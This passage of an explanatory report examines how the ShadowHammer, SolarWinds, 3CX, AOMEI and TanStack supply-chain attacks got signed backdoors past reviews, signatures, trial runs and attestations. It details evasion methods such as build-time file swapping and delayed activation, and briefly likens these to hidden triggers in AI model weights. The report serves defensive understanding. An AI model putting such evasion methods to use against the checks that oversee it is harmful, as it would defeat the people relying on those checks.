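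These figures overstate the test's chance of catching the malware, because a targeted machine in the test must also receive a version of the file that lists its address, and somebody must notice the second download. A laboratory computer would almost certainly show nothing, however often the testers ran the update, because the attackers had no reason to list its network card. Releasing the update to a small group first would have had the same weakness.

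In June 2018, some Reddit users became suspicious of a "critical" ASUS update that had no name or version number. One uploaded a file to VirusTotal, found a valid signature and no malware, and was partly reassured. Kaspersky later found that the uploaded file was not one of the altered updates and may have been Live Update itself. When another user reported a similar update in September, ASUS suggested a virus scan.

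Comparing the malicious file with ASUS's own archive could have exposed it without triggering the backdoor. On 1 February 2019, ASUS gave Kaspersky all its Live Update tools from 2018 onwards, and every one was clean and signed with other certificates. The malicious file had a genuine ASUS signature but matched none of them.

Kaspersky discovered the attack with a new tool that looked for suspicious code hidden inside legitimate programs. Bellovin suggested that large software makers could do something similar by having an independent team download their patches anonymously and take them apart. Anonymity would make it harder for an attacker to send the team a clean copy. Bellovin acknowledged that this would be expensive, and that some patches come in many versions. (A model can also have a hidden trigger, and its weights are much harder to read than a program's code.)

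Even taking a file apart may not reveal the targets. Kaspersky (2026) describes an attack on DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disk images. From 8 April 2026, the program's official website offered installers that contained a backdoor and had the developer's valid signature. Kaspersky saw thousands of attempted infections in more than 100 countries. The attackers sent most of the affected machines only a program that collected information about the computer, and sent a further backdoor to about a dozen. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers used this information to choose their targets, so the installer did not need to contain a list of them.

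This method was easier to detect than the one used at ASUS because each infected computer contacted the attackers' server. A tester watching the network could have noticed that traffic even on a machine the attackers were not targeting. Kaspersky discovered the DAEMON Tools attack after about a month, whereas ShadowHammer had gone undetected for more than seven months.

### AOMEI: tampering for minutes at a time

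Attackers can also limit an attack by time. AOMEI Backupper, a Windows backup program from a company registered in Hong Kong, regularly contacts AOMEI's servers for updates and promotional pop-ups. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram, 2026) explains how attackers exploited these connections. One configuration file specifies which package Backupper downloads and its checksum, a hash used to confirm that the right package arrived. A second file controls what the pop-up service displays and runs.

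Backupper did not check a signature on either file, so an attacker who could edit the first one could make it list a malicious package with a matching checksum. The program used an encrypted connection, but this protected files only in transit, and the attackers had changed the files on the server.

A signature check on the configuration files would have blocked this attack if AOMEI had kept the signing key where the attackers could not use it. The check would not have stopped the ASUS attackers, because they could produce valid signatures.

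The tampering took place between April and July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026). Each time, the attackers restored the genuine files after five to ten minutes. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) lists three confirmed windows: ten minutes on 28 May, six on 16 July and five on 20 July. Only computers that checked for updates during a window received the malicious package. Google identified affected organisations in 11 countries and thinks there were probably more windows.

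A tester who downloaded the files once a day at a random time would have had about a 1.5% chance of hitting any of the three windows. Hourly downloads would have raised that to roughly 30%, and catching all three windows would have required a download about every five minutes. Even during a window, a test machine might have shown nothing, because the malware was designed to stop if it found certain security products or could not determine the computer's location, which could well happen in an isolated laboratory.

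The program that installed the malware deleted itself, and VirusTotal had no record of its hash, so Santharam and colleagues had to reconstruct the attack from what their company's security software had recorded on customers' computers. They later found a matching sample.

Their company, ManageEngine, warned AOMEI in June. *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026) reports that AOMEI at first blamed someone intercepting its updates in transit. It fixed some possible weaknesses without finding the cause, and the attackers struck at least twice more. AOMEI found traces of them in its server logs only after ManageEngine supplied the exact time of one change. By 20 October, AOMEI had released a free detection tool but had not yet identified or notified the customers whose computers were infected.

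## How did SolarWinds come to sign a backdoor it had not written?

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, which organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. In the spring of 2020 it sent customers Orion updates that had a valid SolarWinds signature but contained a backdoor, known as SUNBURST. The attackers had altered the program while the company's build server was compiling it. SolarWinds then signed the result as it signed any other release, so the attackers did not need its signing key. The attackers at ASUS, by contrast, had altered a finished program and then had to get it signed again.

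Orion was an attractive target because administrators trust it to run throughout their networks. An intruder who controls such a product can more easily move between machines, gain further privileges and copy data, as three US defence officials told a Senate subcommittee (McKeown, Joyce and Chase, 2021, *Future Cybersecurity Architectures*).

### A rehearsal in October 2019

The earliest suspicious activity that investigators had found by January 2021 dated from September 2019, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*. Krebs on Security (2021) gives the date as 4 September. The attackers could have got in earlier, and Zero Day's *Research Uncovers New Command Servers Used in SolarWinds Campaign* dates their entry to "in or before September 2019". None of these accounts explains how they got in. SolarWinds told investors in its *Form 8-K* (December 2020) that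 someone had also compromised the company's email, and that it was investigating whether this was connected to the attack on the build system.

The attackers first tested whether they could insert code into a build, apparently through changes to the October 2019 release of Orion that had no other purpose. SolarWinds sent that release to customers, so the attackers could see that altered code would be compiled, signed and distributed without anyone stopping it. They kept testing until November, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*.

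They began inserting the real backdoor on 20 February 2020. The security company CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds investigate, analysed the program the attackers had used and named it SUNSPOT. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* reports that, according to a timestamp in the program, it was compiled the same day. Attackers can forge such timestamps, but this one fits SolarWinds' own timeline.

### Swapping one file during the build

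A build server works from a copy of the source code in the company's repository, a central store that records every change and who made it. SolarWinds' server used a Microsoft program called MSBuild to manage the compiling. SUNSPOT tampered only with the server's copy.

SUNSPOT started whenever the build server did, under a name that resembled a Windows component. Once a second it checked whether MSBuild was running. If it was, SUNSPOT read MSBuild's memory to find out which product was being built. If the product was Orion, SUNSPOT backed up one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and replaced it with a version that also contained the source code of SUNBURST. The compiler then processed this file along with the rest of Orion. SUNSPOT waited for MSBuild to finish, restored the original file and deleted the backup.

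The attackers seem to have worried most about a failed build, because SolarWinds' developers would have investigated it and might have found SUNSPOT. The program therefore hashed the original InventoryManager.cs and replaced it only if the hash matched the one it expected. CrowdStrike thinks this was to make sure that the replacement was compatible. If a developer had just added a function to the file that other parts of Orion used, the attackers' version, based on the older file, would have lacked the function and the build would have failed. Because of the check, SUNSPOT would instead have done nothing, and SolarWinds would have released a clean version of Orion.

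SUNSPOT also checked the hash of the replacement file, which it stored in encrypted form, to make sure the file had decrypted correctly. The attackers suppressed compiler warnings about their own code, since these could have appeared in the build logs. They probably also had a way to shut SUNSPOT down safely. When it received a particular signal, it finished any replacement under way before stopping, whereas killing the program could have left altered source code on the server.

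A developer who read InventoryManager.cs in the repository would have found only SolarWinds' own code. SolarWinds told investors on 14 December 2020 that the backdoor was not in the repository. The same month, the security company ReversingLabs concluded that the attackers had "directly modified" the source code (The Hacker News, 2020). Both statements are consistent with CrowdStrike's analysis, published the following January, which found that the attackers modified the source code only in the build server's copy and only while a build was running.

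### What the signed update did

The build produced a component of Orion that worked normally and also contained the SUNBURST backdoor. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) examined a copy that SolarWinds had signed on 24 March 2020. The company signed several updates containing the backdoor between March and May and posted them on its update site.

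After installation, SUNBURST did nothing until its file was at least 12 to 14 days old, with the exact threshold chosen at random. An organisation that tested an update for a week before installing it everywhere would have seen only Orion's normal behaviour. The backdoor also required the computer to belong to a Windows domain, the kind of centrally managed network that organisations use, so it would not have run on a stand-alone test machine. If it found certain antivirus or analysis tools running, it stopped and tried again later. It also disabled some security services.

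SUNBURST then looked up an internet address that contained the victim's domain name in encoded form. This told the attackers which organisation they had reached, and they could answer each one differently. Some answers made the backdoor shut down permanently. Others directed it to a server that could send it commands to copy files, run programs or restart the machine. As in the DAEMON Tools attack, the attackers could choose their targets after the malware had arrived.

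SUNBURST disguised its traffic as that of the Orion Improvement Program, a genuine SolarWinds feature, and hid what it learned about the computer in one of Orion's own settings files. The attackers' replies looked like ordinary data, with the commands scattered among long strings of digits and letters. FireEye called the campaign's secrecy some of the best it had seen.

The attackers installed further malware in networks that interested them. However, they preferred to use stolen passwords and ordinary remote access, and often removed their backdoors once they had these. Uninstalling Orion would not have been enough to remove the attackers.

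### How FireEye found it

On 8 December 2020 FireEye disclosed that intruders had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences, and its investigation led to Orion. The company notified SolarWinds on 12 December, according to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*. The next day FireEye published its analysis of a file that SolarWinds had signed almost nine months earlier.

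After the backdoor was discovered, SolarWinds identified two earlier customer support cases that it believes may have been related. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but they did not find the cause. The second came in November 2020, and SolarWinds did not find the backdoor then either.

By that time the attackers had left the build server. They had removed their code in June 2020, and releases built afterwards were clean. Only customers who installed that spring's Orion updates received SUNBURST. Installing a later release removed the backdoor, but SolarWinds warned that intruders might already have used it to get into the server.

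### Who received it and who was chosen

SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers and estimated that fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued with the FBI and two intelligence bodies, said that the attackers had gone further with "a much smaller number". MeriTalk reported that in February 2021 the White House adviser Anne Neuberger put that number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is about one in 165 of the organisations that received the backdoor. The true proportion may be lower, because the attackers also entered some networks by other routes.

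The attackers had complete access to files and email from the nine agencies and the companies they chose, according to Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*. At the Justice Department they reached about 3% of email accounts, and the department presumes they stole unclassified information, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog finds just two DOJ agencies adhering to supply chain risk requirements*. The Energy Department found malware only on its business networks, according to PubKGroup's *DOE*. Investigators found the attackers' second-stage malware at the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the administrative office of the federal courts, according to Krebs on Security.

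The US armed forces also installed the backdoor. David McKeown, the Defense Department's chief information security officer, told the Senate in April 2021 that the department ran 1,500 copies of Orion, 560 of them backdoored, Federal News Network reported. He said that none of the department's sensors had detected any sign of the attackers using the backdoor, and that teams had searched more thoroughly "in a few instances" and found nothing. The written testimony states that the department's network "was not compromised".

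That may be right, but it does not show that the department's defences worked. An official at US Cyber Command said those defences had kept the attackers from advancing beyond "the toehold they had", according to The Record. If nobody ever tried to use the backdoor, as McKeown's account suggests, the defences were never tested. The attackers ignored almost everyone who received SUNBURST, and they may have ignored the military's 560 copies for reasons unrelated to its defences. The full version of the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Components' Response to the SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (2022) is classified, and the public can see only a redacted copy.

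A general quoted in AFCEA's *DISA and JFHQ-DODIN's Orchestrated Response to SolarWinds* pointed out that organisations had to spend money to find out whether the attackers had compromised them through the backdoor, even when the answer was no.

### Why every check passed

Between the developers' source code and a customer's server, Orion went through several checks, and SUNBURST passed all of them.

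| Check | What it could catch | Why SUNBURST passed |
|---|---|---|
| Source review | A malicious change in the repository | The attackers changed nothing in the repository |
| Build | Code that fails to compile or causes warnings | The replacement file fitted the rest of Orion, and the attackers had suppressed its warnings |
| Signing | A file that did not come from SolarWinds' release process | The file did come from that process |
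| Update server | A package that SolarWinds had not published | SolarWinds had published it |
| Customer's signature check | A file changed after signing, or signed by someone else | Nobody had changed it, and SolarWinds had signed it |
| Customer's trial run | Suspicious behaviour in the first days | SUNBURST stayed inactive for up to two weeks |

Most of these checks gave the correct answer, but none of them compared the finished product with the source code that the developers had approved. The server compiled an altered version of that code, which the reviewers never saw. SolarWinds then signed the hash of the resulting product, and each customer confirmed that the file they had received was the one SolarWinds had signed.

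Someone could have detected the backdoor by compiling the same source code again on a clean machine and comparing the result with the compromised build, since only the compromised build contained the backdoor. SolarWinds later adopted separate builds to allow this comparison. It takes some preparation, because two untampered builds can also differ, for example because compilers often write the time into the files they produce. Another safeguard is a provenance attestation, a signed record of which source, build system and steps produced a file, though the record can be wrong if the attacker controls the machine that writes it.

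While SUNSPOT was still on the build server, the next build would have contained the same backdoor, and SolarWinds would have signed it. Better protection for the signing key or a new certificate would not have prevented this.

### Thompson's compiler

A program can contain a backdoor that is missing from its source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained this in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, decades before the SolarWinds attack. He credited the idea to an Air Force study of the security of the Multics operating system.

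Thompson imagined altering a compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and, when compiling it, added a second password known only to the attacker. Nobody could find the password by reading the login program's source, but someone might find the alteration by reading the compiler's source.

Thompson then added a second alteration to hide the first. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they use each version of the compiler to build the next. The second alteration made the compiler detect its own source code and insert both alterations into the new compiler. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the resulting compiler and deletes the alterations from the source. The source code of the compiler and the login program then contains no trace of the backdoor, but every new compiler built with the old one inherits both alterations,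 and every login program it compiles accepts the secret password. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from code they have no reason to trust.

SolarWinds is a real case of what Thompson warned about. The source in the repository was clean, the product had a backdoor, and a perfect review of Orion's source would have missed it. The people who relied on that review were also relying, perhaps without thinking about it, on the machine that turned the source into a program. (Training is a comparable step for an AI model, since it produces the weights.)

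SUNSPOT was a separate program on the build server, not part of the compiler, and Microsoft's compiler correctly translated the source code it received. The backdoor therefore could not reproduce itself as Thompson's did. In Thompson's attack, programmers could rebuild both the compiler and the login program from clean source and still have the backdoor. Once the SolarWinds attackers removed their code from the company's systems, the next build of Orion was clean.

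SUNSPOT was also easier to find than Thompson's alterations. It was a file on the server's disk, it kept a log, and the malicious source code was readable during each build. Thompson's alterations exist only in the compiled compiler, so someone would have to search its machine code to find them.

The two attacks also need different remedies. Building Orion on a second, clean server and comparing the results would have exposed SUNSPOT. If both servers used Thompson's altered compiler, the results would match and both would contain the backdoor. The second build would have to use a different compiler, preferably one with a separate history. W32/Induc.A, the virus that altered files used by the Delphi compiler, was closer to Thompson's attack than SUNSPOT was, because the programs it infected could infect other developers' tools.

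### Attribution and consequences

In January 2021 US agencies called the attackers "likely Russian in origin" and thought they were gathering intelligence. On 15 April the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, with "high confidence", but did not include the evidence. Britain also blamed the SVR that day, as Ashdown (2021) reported. CrowdStrike's analysis did not link the malware to any known group, and SolarWinds said it had not independently verified who was responsible. FireEye's researchers had at first treated the attackers as an unknown group, but in 2022 they identified them as APT29, a name for hackers working for the SVR.

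The United States expelled ten Russian diplomatic staff and imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies. These measures were also a response to other Russian actions, including attempts to influence the 2020 election, so it is hard to say how much of the punishment was for the SolarWinds attack.

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, over what the company had told investors about its security. The case did not decide whether a software maker is liable for signing malware by mistake. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). A year later the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, but no settlement followed. The SEC's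 *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) announced on 20 November 2025 that the agency was dropping the case, and it cannot bring the same claims again. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) explains that SolarWinds and Brown accepted no conditions except giving up any claims against the government over the lawsuit.

The attack also changed how the US government buys and runs software. The Defense Department sped up its move to "zero trust", a design that keeps checking whether a program may use data and other systems, even after the department has approved it for the network. Zero trust would not stop a signed backdoor from being installed, but it should limit what an intruder could reach through it. An executive order of May 2021 led to a rule requiring companies that sell software to federal agencies to attest that they develop it securely.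 In April 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Defense Department had not consistently collected these attestations from its suppliers. The White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement in January 2026 and let each agency decide what to require.

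## How did one signed program lead to the compromise of another at 3CX?

3CX makes telephone software for businesses. In March 2023 the company released Windows and Mac versions of its desktop client that had valid 3CX signatures and contained malware. Attackers had altered the client on 3CX's own build machines before the company signed it, much as others had done at SolarWinds. The 3CX attackers had got into the company through another company's signed program, a discontinued trading platform called X_TRADER.

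3CX brought in the security company Mandiant, which published its findings on 20 April 2023 as *3CX Software Supply Chain Compromise Initiated by a Prior Software Supply Chain Compromise*. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* summarises them. A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software they install from someone else. Mandiant had never before seen one such attack lead to another, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Kaspersky had suspected a similar link between the CCleaner and ASUS attacks but could not show it.

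### From X_TRADER to the 3CX client

Most of the dates below come from Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*, which draws on information from Mandiant and Trading Technologies, the maker of X_TRADER.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | Trading Technologies retires X_TRADER |
| November 2021 | Attackers sign a tampered X_TRADER installer, and it appears on the company's website |
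| February 2022 | Google finds that North Korean hackers have planted code on the same website to infect visitors |
| 2022, exact date unknown | A 3CX employee installs the tampered X_TRADER on a personal computer |
| Two days after that infection | Earliest known sign of the attackers in 3CX's network |
| October 2022 | The certificate used to sign the installer expires |
| March 2023 | Customers begin downloading the malicious 3CX client |
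| 30 March 2023 | 3CX acknowledges the problem |

The installer put a backdoor called VEILEDSIGNAL on the employee's computer, which gave the attackers administrator rights there. Mandiant concluded that they then stole the employee's 3CX login. This is a strong inference, because the intruders first appeared at 3CX using that login on the company's VPN, which staff use to connect remotely. They collected more passwords and moved between machines until they reached the Windows and Mac build servers, and installed different malware on each. Mandiant had "high confidence" that the group, which it calls UNC4736, was linked to North Korea.

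It is unclear how long the attackers were inside 3CX. Trading Technologies recorded the last download of the tampered installer on 26 July 2022, so the employee had probably downloaded it by then but could have installed it later. ReversingLabs reported that the security company Volexity had found signs that the attackers had access by November 2022, which would have given them at least four months before anyone noticed. SecurityWeek's *Cascading Supply Chain Attack* suggests that they may have got in much earlier.

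The sources also differ on when the installer appeared. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) says attackers compromised the website two months before it was known to offer the tampered X_TRADER, while the company's count of downloads starts on 1 November 2021. If the company is right, the installer was already on the website when Google discovered the attack on it, and remained there for months after Google made that attack public in March 2022.

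### A retired product with a valid certificate

Trading Technologies began phasing out X_TRADER in 2018, according to iTnews Asia's *Obsolete financial trading software led to 3CX vulnerability*. But the software's certificate remained valid until October 2022, two and a half years after the product's retirement, because a certificate's expiry date doesn't change when the publisher stops selling the software, and nobody had revoked this one.

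Nobody has explained how the attackers obtained the signature. Zero Day raised the question of how Trading Technologies' systems could have built and signed a discontinued product without anyone noticing. The attackers may not have needed those systems, since with a copied key they could have altered an old installer and signed it elsewhere. It is also unclear how the installer got onto the website. The company said it stopped hosting X_TRADER after early 2020, yet Mandiant found that people could still download it in 2022. Both could be true, because attackers who controlled part of the website could have put the program back.

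This certificate would have been much easier to revoke than Realtek's, because Trading Technologies said it had signed no other product with it. If the company had asked for revocation effective from the end of April 2020, timestamped copies of the genuine program could have stayed valid, and the attackers' signature would have failed on any computer that checked for revocation.

A certificate with a shorter lifetime might have had the same effect without anyone having to remember it. Under today's limit of 460 days, a certificate issued before X_TRADER's retirement would have expired by early August 2021, about three months before the attackers signed their installer. An alert on the signing key could also have worked, because the company had released no new version since April 2020 and any later signature on X_TRADER was suspicious.

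Shutting the product down also made the attack harder to investigate. Trading Technologies told Zero Day that it had "literally turned off everything that was running it" and could not go back to examine the servers. The certificate had expired by April 2023 but had not been revoked, so a computer could still have accepted the installer if the attackers had timestamped it.

### Trading Technologies' objection

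Trading Technologies objected to the term "supply-chain attack". A spokesperson told Zero Day that the company had no relationship with 3CX and had never supplied it with software. X_TRADER was a specialised product for institutions that trade derivatives, and clients had received 18 months of notices that support would end. Trading Technologies saw no reason for a 3CX employee to download X_TRADER. 3CX has not explained the download, according to ReversingLabs.

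The objection matters most for deciding who was responsible. Trading Technologies could hardly have warned 3CX, which was not a client. It had no control over what 3CX's employees installed or could reach from their own computers, but it did control the certificate and the website.

The lack of a business relationship makes the case more worrying for anyone trying to prevent such attacks. Many organisations keep a list of their suppliers and ask each one about security. X_TRADER would not have been on 3CX's list, so even a thorough review of those suppliers would have missed how the attackers got in.

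The objection is also weaker for some of the other victims. Symantec's *X_Trader Supply Chain Attack Affects Critical Infrastructure Organizations in U.S. and Europe* identified four more infected organisations, two in energy and two in financial trading. Trading Technologies' business includes energy futures, so some of the four may have been former clients.

### Two signatures and Apple's approval

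3CX built its client with Electron, a framework that supplies the same standard libraries to many desktop applications. In the Windows version, the attackers changed two of these libraries. They hid encrypted code in d3dcompiler, which had Microsoft's signature, and altered ffmpeg to decrypt and run that code. ReversingLabs' *Red flags flew over software supply chain-compromised 3CX update* found 3CX's signature on two of the altered ffmpeg files. ReversingLabs thought 3CX's build process had probably signed the library automatically, in which case the attackers did not need to steal its signing key.

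In the first days of the investigation, ReversingLabs also inferred that the attackers had replaced the libraries in a repository from which 3CX's build fetched them. Mandiant later found malware on the build servers, so the attackers could have made the change there instead.

*Smooth Operator* (2023), an analysis by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirms that the malicious Mac package had 3CX's signature and that Apple had notarized it. Notarization includes an automated malware scan, which evidently missed the malicious code. That code was only in the part of the library for Intel processors, and it waited between seven and 20 days before contacting a server, much as SUNBURST had.

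The Mac malware then downloaded a second program that had no developer's certificate and that Apple had not notarized. The infected client ran it anyway. The program sent the attackers the user's 3CX account name and domain and deleted itself from the disk. The NCSC thinks it was probably meant to help the attackers decide which victims to pursue.

A comparison with the previous Windows release could have exposed the tampering, even without the source code. The Microsoft library had changed after Microsoft signed it, for no apparent reason, and ffmpeg had a compilation date 18 days earlier than most of the other libraries. ReversingLabs has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells software that makes such comparisons and later helped 3CX rebuild its pipeline, but the differences were concrete and 3CX could have found them before release.

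### Why Microsoft's signature still looked valid

Windows still showed Microsoft's signature on d3dcompiler as valid after the attackers added data to the file. SC Media's *3CX breach highlights Windows flaw with non-mandatory fix* explains that they used CVE-2013-3900, a weakness Microsoft had disclosed almost ten years earlier.

A signed Windows program usually contains its own signature. The signed hash cannot cover that signature, because adding the signature would change the hash. Windows therefore excludes from the hash the part of the file that holds the signature and certificates, the fields that record that part's position and size, and a checksum. Microsoft's *MS13-098* (2013) describes how people could put other data in that part of the file.

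The earlier toy file of 12, 20 and 6 has its signature, 14, stored at the end. The computer hashes the first three numbers and gets 5, which matches 14³ mod 33. If someone adds two numbers after the 14, the computer still hashes only the first three, and the check passes. A stricter check would treat the file as unsigned because of the extra numbers.

Data added in this way does not run by itself, because the hash still covers all the program's executable code, so some other code has to read it. Microsoft learned of the problem from installers whose developer had stored a download address there so they could sign one file and then produce different versions of it. Someone replaced the address, and the installer downloaded and ran a different program without checking it. At 3CX, the altered ffmpeg library read the hidden data.

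Microsoft released the stricter check in December 2013 and planned to turn it on for everyone in June 2014. It postponed this to August, then abandoned the plan on 29 July because the "impact to existing software could be high" (Microsoft, 2013). Installers that publishers customise for each download were the most likely to stop working properly. Revoking a widely used certificate can also disrupt existing software.

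Microsoft's *WinVerifyTrust Signature Validation Vulnerability* (2022), last revised in December 2024, says the stricter check is off unless someone enables it, and that attackers have exploited the weakness. Upgrading to Windows 11 can remove the setting, according to gHacks' *Malware exploits decade old Windows bug, which has an opt-in fix*, so an administrator who has enabled it may need to confirm it is still on after an upgrade. Microsoft also acknowledged in 2013 that, even with the check enabled, a developer could put unverified data inside the signature structure itself.

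Turning the check on would probably not have stopped the 3CX attack. Windows would have reported d3dcompiler as unsigned, which might have made security software more likely to flag it. But the code that read and ran the hidden data was in ffmpeg, which 3CX had signed. The attackers could also have hidden their data in another file.

### A week of ignored warnings

On 22 March 2023, a customer wrote on 3CX's forum that SentinelOne's security software was flagging the desktop client and asked whether other products were doing the same. Others reported similar alerts. 3CX ran the client through VirusTotal, found no warnings and assumed SentinelOne was wrong. Its support team took no action for a week, according to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*.

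Many customers also dismissed the alerts as false alarms and configured their security software to allow the client. The mistake was understandable, since the program was a genuine 3CX release from the official update service. But a clean VirusTotal result was weak evidence that the client was safe, because products like SentinelOne's also watch what a program does when it runs.

CrowdStrike gave 3CX details of the malware on 29 March. The next day, 3CX's chief executive publicly confirmed it and advised customers to uninstall the client. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* lists two affected Windows versions and four Mac versions. The earliest Mac version, 18.11.1213, has the same number as the Windows release that ReversingLabs treated as the last clean one, so malicious code seems to have reached Mac users one update earlier than Windows users.

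Nobody has established how many people installed these versions, and Mandiant did not know how many had downloaded them. 3CX said it had more than 600,000 customer organisations and 12 million daily users, but those figures cover its whole phone system. Fewer people must have been exposed, because only those who ran an affected version of the desktop client were at risk.

As at SolarWinds, the attackers pursued only a few of the computers they reached. Axios' *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023) reports that Kaspersky saw them target a handful of cryptocurrency companies. MITRE also lists defence among the targeted sectors. When Mandiant published its report, there was no evidence that the attackers had stolen any cryptocurrency.

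### The software a publisher installs

Trading Technologies counted only 97 people who had downloaded the tampered X_TRADER, but one of them worked for 3CX, whose software hundreds of thousands of organisations used. An attacker can therefore reach many people through an obscure program if an employee of a widely used software publisher installs it.

Publishers use a great deal of other companies' software. Suppose that a publisher's employees run programs from 200 companies, and that each company has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of releasing malware with its own valid signature. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

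1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. Most such incidents would never reach the build servers, and the real probabilities are unknown. But each of the 200 companies also installs software from others, so the publisher cannot work out its exposure from its own list of programs.

A compromise can also spread through the libraries developers use. Vanderlee and Carrera, writing for Google in 2026, describe a series of large attacks through open-source software in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Both of OpenAI's exposures that spring began with a tampered library.

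A publisher's signature is therefore only as trustworthy as the software on every machine that can reach its build or signing systems. At 3CX, those machines included an employee's personal computer. Customers who accepted the client because 3CX had signed it were also relying on Trading Technologies to protect the certificate used to sign a product it no longer sold.

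## Do signed records of how software was built close the gap?

Provenance attestations are signed records of how a file was built. They are the main technical answer to attacks like those on SolarWinds and 3CX, in which publishers unknowingly signed altered builds. But in May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a set of open-source libraries for building web applications, with valid attestations. Similar attacks on Red Hat and AsyncAPI followed in June and July.

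### What the records contain

An attestation includes the file's hash, so it applies only to that file. It also lists the source repository, the exact version of the source, the workflow that built the file, and the service that ran the workflow. For many JavaScript packages, that service is GitHub, which also hosts the source code. The finished package then goes to npm, the public registry where developers download it.

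A specification called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can rely on such a record.

| Build level | What it requires | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The publisher provides a record of how it built the file | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version; an attacker can easily forge the record |
| Level 2 | A hosted service runs the build, and the record is signed | Changes to the file after the build, and impostor packages built from someone else's source |
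| Level 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach | Tampering with one build from another, and forging the record from inside a build |

SolarWinds might have been compromised even with attestations. SUNSPOT replaced a source file after the build server had copied the approved code, so the attestation would have listed the correct source for a backdoored program. Level 3 would have made the attack harder because it requires isolated builds, which should start clean, and SUNSPOT stayed on the server between builds.

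### Certificates that last ten minutes

Someone has to sign the attestation, and a thief could steal their signing key. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, deals with this by giving each build a key that it uses once and discards.

The build job first creates a new key pair and gets an identity token from GitHub. The token is short-lived and identifies the repository, workflow and branch the job belongs to. (A branch is a separate line of changes within a repository, and projects usually release from one called "main".) Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the new public key to that identity. The job signs the attestation and discards the private key. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, so anyone can later confirm that the job signed while its certificate was valid.

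This would have hindered whoever took Realtek's key, which still worked seven weeks after its first known use. The log is meant to expose secret signing. Nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, so a project that watches the log can spot a release it did not make.

npm uses the same identity tokens to decide who may upload a package. Under "trusted publishing", a project tells npm which repository and workflow it releases from, and npm accepts uploads from a job whose token matches. The project no longer has to store a long-lived npm password or token, which earlier attackers had often stolen.

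### What a customer's policy would check

A valid signature on an attestation shows that the record is genuine. The customer still needs a policy stating which repositories, branches and build services are acceptable. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces the attestation from one of the malicious TanStack packages, and the values in that attestation would have satisfied a sensible policy.

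| Field | What a policy might require | Value on the malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The project's official repository | TanStack/router |
| Branch | A branch used for releases | main |
| Workflow | The project's release workflow | release.yml |
| Build service | One the customer trusts | A machine hosted by GitHub |

Such a policy stops some attacks. If someone steals an npm password and uploads malware built on a laptop, the package will have no attestation from TanStack's repository. The TanStack attacker got past the policy by running code inside the official release job.

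### How the attacker reached the release job

TanStack's *Postmortem*, published on the day of the attack, explains how this happened. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project on GitHub by opening a "pull request". TanStack had a workflow that built each proposed change to measure its effect on package size. The workflow used a GitHub trigger called pull_request_target, so GitHub treated each run as belonging to TanStack's own repository and started it without anyone's approval, even when the code came from a stranger.

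The workflow's author had seen the danger and given the measuring job read-only permissions. But those permissions did not cover the cache, a store of downloaded libraries that jobs reuse to save time, and the measuring job shared its cache with the release job.

At 11:11 UTC on 11 May, the attacker's code ran in the measuring job, altered the cached libraries and stored them under the name the release job would look for. Anyone could work out that name from a public file. By 11:31 the attacker had reverted the pull request so that it showed no differences, and closed it.

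Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release job, and the job loaded the altered libraries. The attacker's code then searched the memory of the program running the job, took its identity token, and used the token to upload malicious packages straight to npm. The job's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. A second release job, started a minute after the first, loaded the same cache, and the attacker published another version of each of the 42 packages.

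TanStack had not confirmed every step when it published this account. It still had to check the logs to see whether the measuring job had used the caching component it suspected.

Sigstore's short-lived certificates did not stop the attack, because the attacker needed the token for only a few minutes and each new job supplied another. They did limit what the attacker could do later, because the attacker had no signing key to keep using after TanStack deleted its caches that evening.

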